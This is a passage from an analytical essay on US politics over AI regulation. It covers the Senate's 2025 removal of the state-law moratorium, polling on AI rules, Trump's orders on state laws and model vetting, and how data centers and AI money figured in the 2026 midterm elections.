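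Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, sponsored the moratorium in the Senate. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal broadband grants, according to the Center for American Progress in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The bill added $500 million to these grants, but the think tank, which opposed the moratorium, argued that states could also have lost their share of the existing $42.5 billion programme.

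On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the moratorium from the bill. In their letter, they praised the rest of the bill as "a win for the American people" and objected only to this "one small portion of it" (Republican governors, 2025). Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, formerly Trump's press secretary, led the group. Many of these governors' states had AI laws that they wanted to keep, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). The 17 states had 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota.

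Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years and spared some state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, if those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal after about a day. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) recounts that by the evening of 30 June she was sponsoring an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate passed the amendment at around 4:30 the next morning.

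### What the polls asked

Two polls on the moratorium appeared while Congress was debating it, and its opponents paid for both. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,022 voters with Echelon Insights and published the results on 29 May in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, had YouGov question 763 people who had voted in 2024 and reported the results in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. The table shows the main results in percent.

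| Poll | What voters were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Whether they agreed that AI is exciting but risky and "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81 agreed |
| The same | Whether the budget bill should stop states from regulating AI for ten years | 59 opposed |
| The same | Whether the provision changed their support for the budget bill | 52 less likely to support it, 15 more likely |
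| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55 opposed, 18 supported, 27 not sure |

The 81 percent figure is the least useful of these, because the statement contained an argument against the moratorium and none for it. Opposition was 22 points lower when the same survey asked about the provision itself. The Institute for Family Studies asked a short, neutral question and found similar opposition, so 55 to 59 percent is a reasonable estimate.

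Republican voters were less united. In Common Sense Media's poll, 78 percent of them agreed with the statement about the sidelines, but only 50 percent opposed the provision and 31 percent supported it. Public Citizen, a consumer group that also opposed the moratorium, compiled surveys in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In one of them, Trump voters opposed preemption by 43 percent to 25 percent, and about a third had no opinion. A Republican senator could have supported the moratorium without defying a large majority of Republican voters, though more of them opposed it than supported it.

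A Democrat who already hated the budget bill could truthfully answer that the moratorium made them less likely to support it. The question about the bill is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the moratorium could have lost politicians support.

In April, before the moratorium existed, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts with no stake in it polled Americans about AI regulation. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 58 percent wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. They note that Congress's decision matched public opinion "whatever motivated lawmakers", but do not claim that public opinion caused it.

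### The votes that mattered

The 99 to 1 vote overstates the Senate's opposition to the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 other senators voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough for a majority, and the rest could not save it. Blackburn and Collins had sponsored the amendment, so only two more were needed. The Markup (2025) reported that a handful of Republicans had objected that the moratorium would allow deepfakes to spread, endanger jobs and infringe on the rights of state governments.

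Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. He clearly had not changed his mind, because he promised to revive the idea and in September published a plan for lighter federal regulation of AI. For him and many of his colleagues, voting to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing and given opponents something to use against them. The Center for American Progress, although it opposed preemption, warned against treating the result as proof that nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws.

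Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, had announced two days earlier that he would not run for re-election. That fits List and Sturm's model, in which politicians follow their own views once they no longer need votes, but other retiring senators voted to remove it. Because 99 senators voted the same way, nobody can use this vote to repeat Bouton and colleagues' comparison of senators near and far from an election.

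Explaining the result requires explaining why a few Republicans would not accept even the five-year version, and their own statements are the best place to start. In May, Blackburn told a hearing that Tennessee needed its law protecting artists' voices and images from AI imitations, and that Congress should pass a national law before any moratorium, as IAPP reported. Tennessee's music industry had obvious reasons to want this law. When she abandoned the compromise six weeks later, she said it could let "Big Tech" continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and again asked for federal protections first.

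These reasons are consistent, and they concern specific groups rather than the public's general wish for AI regulation. Senators rarely admit they fear losing votes, so their silence about it proves little. Blackburn, who announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee that August, may have been thinking of voters as well as musicians, but she had opposed the moratorium before either poll came out.

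Child-safety groups had also organised quickly. Common Sense Media and three youth and children's groups gathered 77 organisations against the moratorium by 21 May (Common Sense Media, 2025). They later announced that more than 60,000 members of the public had joined the appeal (*More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*). That is only about one American adult in 4,000, and signing an appeal takes little effort, but nobody had organised anything comparable to defend Biden's order. The campaigners also talked about sexual deepfakes and chatbots that befriend children, which are much easier to picture than a report to the Commerce Department.

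### Governors and broadband

State officials probably had the most influence. A moratorium would have taken power away from every governor, attorney general and state legislator, so unlike ordinary voters they had a direct stake in the result. They already had staff, lawyers and access to the press, and could get a senator's attention without first recruiting members. The conflict was closer to what James Q. Wilson called interest group politics, because the moratorium threatened organised groups that could oppose the technology companies on more equal terms.

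The governors' party also mattered. A Republican senator can dismiss a complaint from a Democratic attorney general as partisan more easily than one from Trump's former press secretary or their own governor. The governors gave these senators a way to oppose the moratorium while staying loyal to Trump and supporting his budget.

Some of the opposition had little to do with AI. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators valued their states' AI laws but also worried about losing popular broadband grants. Many of the 17 governors led rural states, where these grants are especially useful. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's office, shows that she had attacked the threat to the grants since early June. Senate procedure helped create this opposition, because the reconciliation rules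 had pushed Cruz to tie the moratorium to the grants.

Procedure can't fully explain the defeat, though. The parliamentarian eventually allowed the moratorium to stay in the bill, as Common Sense Media (2025) complained on 22 June. Reconciliation also made the moratorium easier to pass, because supporters needed only a simple majority. They couldn't win one even though Republicans controlled the Senate, Microsoft and Meta had made the measure a top priority, and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

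Narrow margins on the budget bill gave individual dissenters unusual power. Inside Privacy reports that the Senate passed the final bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House approved it 218 to 214. Two more Republican defections in the House would have produced a tie and defeated the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, had already threatened to vote against it unless the Senate removed the moratorium, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda* (2025). Party leaders who wanted the tax cuts had good reason to give up a provision that most of their voters had never heard of.

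Public opinion was probably a secondary cause. Few people were thinking about AI policy that spring, and the Institute for Family Studies wrote that Americans did not know about the moratorium when the House passed it. Senators could still worry that voters would object once they found out, since 17 governors and dozens of attorneys general could easily tell them what Congress had done. And when most Republicans had nothing left to gain from supporting the moratorium, they took the popular side. If the polls had shown 59 percent in favour of it, more senators would probably have supported it even as it lost, and Cruz would probably have had less reason to vote against his own proposal.

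### Why an order was easier than a bill

The January revocation weakened AI regulation against the wishes of most Americans, as the moratorium would have, and each was part of a much larger package. Trump's list of 78 revocations took effect as soon as he signed it, but the budget bill had to pass through a House committee, the full House and the Senate, so opponents had seven weeks to find the moratorium and attack it. Voters had more notice of the revocation, which Trump first promised in December 2023, but no one could propose an amendment to keep the AI order.

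A legislator also has to worry about being one of the few people who could have stopped a bill. The moratorium vote put every senator on record on a single question about AI, while there is no such record for the revocation.

Removing the moratorium also required far fewer votes than reversing the revocation would have. Four Republican senators were enough to remove the moratorium. To reverse the revocation, Congress would have had to pass a new law and override Trump's veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would have required 20 Republicans in the Senate and dozens in the House. The same popular majority, with the same allies, could therefore defeat the moratorium in July but had no realistic chance of reversing the revocation in January.

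### Trump acts without Congress

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, and on 18 November Trump publicly urged Congress to act. Thirty-six attorneys general objected a week later (NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025), only four fewer than in May, before Trump had campaigned for preemption. In a letter published by the California Democrat Matsui (2025), some House members opposed both the defence-bill plan and an executive order the White House was preparing. The defence bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress left preemption out.

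On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't cancel state laws, so this one put pressure on the states in three ways. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March, and it made states with such laws ineligible for some of the broadband money left after they had paid for new networks. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a national law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, a concession to some of the moratorium's most effective opponents.

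*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), published in *The Guardian*, argued that the order "neutered" the states and gave the industry what it wanted against the will of voters in both parties. Sanders and Schneier were right about the voters. A Navigator Research poll from the month the order was issued found that supporters of more AI regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 points. But "neutered" is too strong, because states went on passing and enforcing AI laws.

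For its first case, the administration carefully chose a 2024 Colorado law requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. It was the only state law that Trump's order singled out. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Officials attacked the law as "woke" rather than as a safety measure, which was an easier argument to make to Republican voters because most of them wanted safety tests for AI.

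Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Three weeks after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The new law relies mainly on telling people when AI has helped make a decision about them, and EPIC, a privacy group, said it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already delayed the original law after heavy criticism from industry. The federal campaign continued in July, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement arguing that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's original one. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that the state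 had already repealed that law.

### The laws that survived

The moratorium's defeat had its largest practical effect in California, which had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill Colson and Ball polled voters about. In September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote, he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

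Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Like Biden's reporting duty, the law mostly requires disclosure and doesn't make companies get permission to release a model. It goes further by making the safety plans public, whereas companies sent their reports under Biden's order only to the government. A moratorium would have made the law unenforceable before Newsom signed it.

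New York followed with the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, while the Senate was still debating the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, then signed it that December, after Trump's order. When Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, later ran for Congress, industry-funded groups spent heavily against him. Illinois has since passed its own law aimed at the largest developers.

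These laws make the January rollback look less complete. Most leading American developers are based in California, and companies usually can't keep separate safety plans for California and Texas, so the disclosures are useful to people everywhere. But California can't give federal agencies the right to see companies' confidential test results. Its law also depends on the state's own politics, and a state can retreat before any court orders it to, as Colorado did.

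### Preemption at the end of 2026

The administration has pressured states, but by late November 2026 neither its task force nor the Federal Trade Commission's argument had led a court to strike down a state AI law. Private companies have also had trouble blocking state laws. In September a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of people, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The judge did not rule that the ban was constitutional, so the case is a weak guide to how courts will treat laws on advanced AI.

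In Congress, supporters of preemption have had to offer more and more in return. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal rules. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state laws. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote a draft that combined some federal regulation with a three-year preemption of state laws, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but would have left state protections for children in place.

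Trahan's revision of 19 November dropped most of that. It proposes "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. Two other bills appeared in early December, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

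Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so a broad preemption bill has little chance there. Trump can still veto anything stricter than he wants, and a federal reporting duty like the one he cancelled will need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will push Congress towards light regulation. If the Democrats and Trump can't agree, California's and New York's laws will remain the main American safety rules for advanced AI.

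## The 2026 midterm elections as a delayed test

The midterms of 3 November 2026 gave voters their first national chance to punish the rollbacks of early 2025. Democrats won control of Congress. They also ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three winning candidates had taken a hard line on data centers, the large computing facilities that train and run AI models.

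The rollbacks may therefore have had a political cost that appeared only after 2025. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought so, saying that voters had sent a clear message in favour of rules for AI and data centers (quoted in Curi, 2026, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*).

But the campaign was much more about data centers than about AI safety rules. Neither Curi's review of the results nor Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) mentions the order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

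### How much AI mattered to voters

Pollsters reported very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters. In October, an NBC News poll found that 3 percent of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A week later, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

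The table compares these and other results. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) gives the figures for NBC's exit poll, the AP Voter Poll and a survey by the firm TrueDot. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes the CBS exit poll, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Buchanan's webinar remark.

| Survey | What voters answered | Percent |
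|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1 |
| NBC, October | AI data centers were the country's most important issue | 3 |
| TrueDot, 29 October | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3 |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25 |
| TrueDot, one half of the sample | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, after a first question that let them answer "no" | 33 |
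| CBS, exit poll | AI data centers were a major factor | Over 50 |
| NBC, exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial factor (23) or a major one (33) | 56 |
| TrueDot, the other half | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57 |

These figures can all be true of the same voters because people had to pick a single issue in some questions and could rate each issue separately in others. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent of voters gave weight to government corruption, 89 percent to the cost of living, 74 percent to the war in Iran and 73 percent to immigration enforcement. Including the 56 percent who gave weight to AI and data centers, the average voter gave weight to almost four of the five issues.

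The two TrueDot figures of 57 and 33 percent come from an experiment. The firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Adding the yes-or-no question lowered the figure by 24 points. Many people will say an issue had some influence on their vote if the question is worded as though it did.

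OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low figure, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two halves of the sample, which took the same survey in the same week. If NBC's 56 percent were inflated to the same degree, the real share would be about 32 percent.

Even a third of voters would be a big change from January 2025, when hardly anyone mentioned technology as a national problem. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September 2026, more than double the share in December. AI still ranked far behind the cost of living and jobs, and people who say an issue influenced them have not necessarily changed their vote.

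NBC's exit poll also listed "AI and data centers" as a single answer, so voters who feared that AI would escape human control cannot be distinguished from those who feared higher electricity bills.

### The local votes on data centers

People in ten states voted directly on data centers the same day. Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures, and the side that opposed development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction. Lundry, who ran a tracker of these votes, counted 47 measures, 46 of which went against data centers. The one exception in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota.

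By Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions usually won easily, with a median of about 77 percent of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the city council's decision to rezone about 546 acres for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

Opinion polls predicted these results far better than they had predicted the votes on background checks for gun buyers. CBS's exit poll found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their own community, almost exactly the median in the local votes. Part of the reason may be that voters' preference for the status quo helped the popular side. Background checks were a new rule, whereas a vote against a data center usually left the land as it was. The places that voted were also not typical, since many had a ballot measure only because residents were already angry.

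AI safety rules mostly consist of procedures, such as testing a model and reporting the results, and procedural measures did worse in these elections than measures about data centers. The restrictive side averaged 81 percent on measures about whether people wanted data centers and 79 percent on measures about a specific project. It averaged 51 percent on five measures that set up a process, such as a public vote on large developments, without mentioning data centers. One of these, in Harwood, would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects, and about 75 percent of the 430 voters rejected it.

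Five votes in small places can't show how the country would vote on a safety review for AI models, and voters may not have realised that these measures concerned data centers. Still, the pattern fits earlier polls, where support for AI safety rules was weakest for particular agencies and bills. Harwood's review sounds a lot like what many AI safety bills propose.

Voters also opposed data centers more when they were closer to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Secret test results at an AI company aren't tied to a place, so they are unlikely to prompt this kind of local opposition.

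### What the AI super PACs spent

Donors with a stake in AI policy also tried to influence the elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. One, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors who had discussed AI policy with Trump over dinner, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

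Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of that money be spent on elections.

Published totals for the election differ because they cover different things. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI spending with the much larger spending of the cryptocurrency industry. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) gives a total for advertisements about data centers, most of which were unrelated to the two networks.

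| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate contests | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, in the general election | Stan |
| $250 million | The AI and cryptocurrency industries together | White |
| $311 million | All advertisements that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 contests | NJTODAY.NEWS |
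| $140 million | Advertisements against data centers by Democratic campaigns and their allies | Newsweek |

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the total at $21.3 million and calculates that this was more than two-fifths of what the networks spent on primaries.

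Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could count this as a success, and other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI safety law would lead to millions of dollars being spent against them. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation over a supporter.

The race also shows a limit to the idea that primaries make it easier for voters to act on AI. A primary takes party differences out of the choice, but if the leading candidates also agree on AI, even a voter who cares only about AI has no reason to prefer one of them. Even with its larger budget, Public First evidently didn't persuade enough voters that Bores would do much more on AI than Lasher.

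After June, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. White explains the money that went to safe seats differently, saying that super PACs give small sums to near-certain winners to buy loyalty and improve their own win rates. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

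The next table shows the competitive contests in which Leading the Future or Public First spent noticeable sums. The South Carolina figure comes from Stan. The rest come from White, who published the morning after the election, when a few other races were still too close to call.

| Contest | What the networks did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost |
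| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican, Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for the Republican, Rhett Marques, in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for the Republican, Pete Ricketts, in his primary | Ricketts won |

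The results follow party more closely than AI policy, although Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Four of these five Republicans lost, whether the industry's allies or its critics had supported them. Stan cites a similar finding by Fortune that most Republicans supported by either camp in the closest races lost.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted even though the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million against Brown. This was the most expensive defeat that night, and it could easily be misread as a defeat for the AI industry's spending.

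### Punishment for AI or an unpopular president

Newsweek makes the most direct case that being close to the AI industry hurt Republicans. It had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87 percent) were boosters. But it doesn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If that share was also about 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans.

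The ratings also suggest that voters would have struggled to punish Republicans over AI safety. On average, Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar scores on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed clearly only on data centers, so a voter who wanted safety tests for new models could not tell which party to choose.

The 2025 fight over state laws featured in the campaign. Curi reports that Democratic groups paid for advertisements attacking House Republicans over a 2025 vote that would have weakened state AI laws, and that Democrats beat Republicans in these districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. The state-law moratorium was only a small part of the budget bill the House approved, but the campaigners still used the vote 17 months later, much as Ralph Nader once used votes on consumer protection.

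This is the best evidence that an attack on AI rules later hurt its supporters politically, but it isn't strong. Nearly every House Republican voted for the budget bill, which passed by one vote, so those who kept their seats had mostly voted the same way as those who lost them. The Democrats also chose to advertise in districts they thought they could win.

Voting the popular way on AI did not protect Republican senators either. Susan Collins of Maine, who had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, and Husted, who had voted for it, both lost.

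Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living can explain most of the result without AI as a factor. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a YouGov survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, 60 percent disapproved of Trump's performance and 38 percent approved. Forty-six percent called the economy poor, and Democrats led the vote for the House by 53 to 44. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections even when conditions are better.

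Reason argued that the midterms were "a data center election after all", but acknowledged that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. This finding comes from an analysis that Dave Vorland posted on X, so it needs some caution. The magazine suggested that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats with less to attack. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* supports this with a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts, in which Republicans were even more negative about data centers than Democrats. Democrats may also have tried the issue more often in places where they were already struggling.

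Exit polls don't show whether data centers changed any votes. CBS News reports that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, and CBS News (2026) found the same in Ohio's Senate race. This would have happened even if the issue had changed no votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed one locally. If these shares also held among each party's voters, and the vote split 53 to 44 in Democrats' favor, about 63 percent of opponents would have been Democratic voters anyway. Most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican.

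A post-election survey of battleground districts by Climate Power, a clean energy advocacy group, showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centers, up from no advantage for either party in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. Democrats had meanwhile spent most of the $234 million that paid for pro-Democratic advertisements about the issue, or at least enough of it for voters to notice. However, the group wanted Democrats to adopt its energy policies, and people who have just voted for a party tend to say it is better on most issues.

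Data centers may well have decided some close races. Brown won by about five points, so the result would have been different if 2.5 of every 100 voters had switched. Data centers could plausibly have moved that many voters in Ohio, which had 21 local data center measures on the ballot. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck. It is much less plausible that data centers produced the Democrats' national lead, and nothing suggests that the repeal of Biden's reporting duty added to it.

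### Whether the anger carries over to safety rules

People opposed data centers mainly because of what the buildings would do to their bills and surroundings. In the TrueDot survey, 23 percent of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, 15 percent named harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. When University of Massachusetts researchers asked people in August to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned environmental damage and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

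Governments can deal with most of these complaints without regulating AI models. Climate Power asked the new Congress to make technology companies pay for the power they need, run new data centers on clean energy and give communities a say. Husted himself sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers required. None of these measures would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model without testing it.

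Many of Trump's most committed supporters evidently wanted AI development to continue but did not want a data center near their homes. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), quoting a CNBC poll, reports that nearly 55 percent of people who identified with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a pause. Only 29 percent would support a data center within ten miles of their home.

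Some evidence points the other way. In the webinar Mills describes, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers. Buchanan had heard people in focus groups call them "soulless", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to collect their personal information. In the TrueDot survey, the 15 percent who named harms from AI outnumbered those who worried most about water.

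Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centers among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. This doesn't necessarily show support for AI safety rules, because "crack down" could mean safety tests, higher taxes or just punishment for rich people whom voters dislike.

A few politicians have tried to connect the two causes. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI infrastructure until the government could require reviews of AI products, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. Their bill would use the popular demand to stop data centers as leverage for the less familiar demand for product reviews. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology executives who warn that their own AI could cause human extinction. Manny Rutinel in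 Colorado and Matt Little in Minnesota, whom Curi describes as AI safety advocates, will join the new Congress if early results hold.

The election therefore probably helped the cause of AI safety rules indirectly. Politicians learned that being friendly to the AI industry can be dangerous, and campaigners gained a group of angry, organised voters to approach. But those voters organised over land and electricity, and they may stop organising once they have won on both.

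### Federal policy in 2026

The federal government had already moved partly back towards AI safety before the midterms. On 2 June 2026, less than 17 months after he cancelled the duty under Biden's order to report test results, Trump signed an order asking AI developers to submit their models for a government review of security risks. In one respect this went further than Biden's order, because it could give the government access to the models themselves before release. But it did not create an AI safety rule, because companies could refuse.

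Polls taken before and after the order both found large majorities in favor of something stricter. YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies on 7 May. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* that 82 percent of voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4 percent were opposed. The Star-Telegram reports that 68 percent of respondents to the AI Policy Institute's poll of 10 and 11 June supported a formal review before the most advanced models could be widely released.

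In May, Trump voters were more likely than Kamala Harris voters to support vetting (90 percent to 79 percent), but in June, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to support a formal review (64 percent to 76 percent). The May question was about vetting by the White House, which many people would have taken to mean Trump, while the June question referred to the government in general. This fits the earlier evidence that Republicans' trust in AI regulation depends on who is president.

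Public opinion is a poor explanation for the timing of the June order because it had barely changed. Majorities had wanted tests before release since at least 2023, including in January 2025, when Trump went the other way. The order also gave the public less than it wanted. According to Mitchell, The New York Times had described a draft that required vetting of all the most advanced models. Her own sources said that vetting would apply only to companies seeking government contracts, and that officials were considering making even that vetting optional. A White House following the polls would have had no reason to weaken the draft.

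Security fears are a better explanation, since Mitchell's sources said that companies would share models early so that the United States could prepare for cyberattacks, and the final order concerned security risks. New capabilities probably caused those fears, because a model has to be good at hacking before its release worries anyone in government, so it makes little sense to treat the two as rival explanations. Industry had also begun to cooperate. Mitchell reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in early May, though the Commerce Department later removed the details from its website.

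Public opinion still made the change easier. Ninety percent of Trump voters favoured vetting, so the president risked little with his own supporters by signing the order five months before the midterms. The Institute for Family Studies gave its results to a conservative news site while officials were still arguing over the draft, presumably to make this point to them.

Members of Congress put forward stronger bills after the election. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe three major proposals as of early December, none of them law. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to the safety mandates that 73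 percent of people chose over no regulation in January 2025. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

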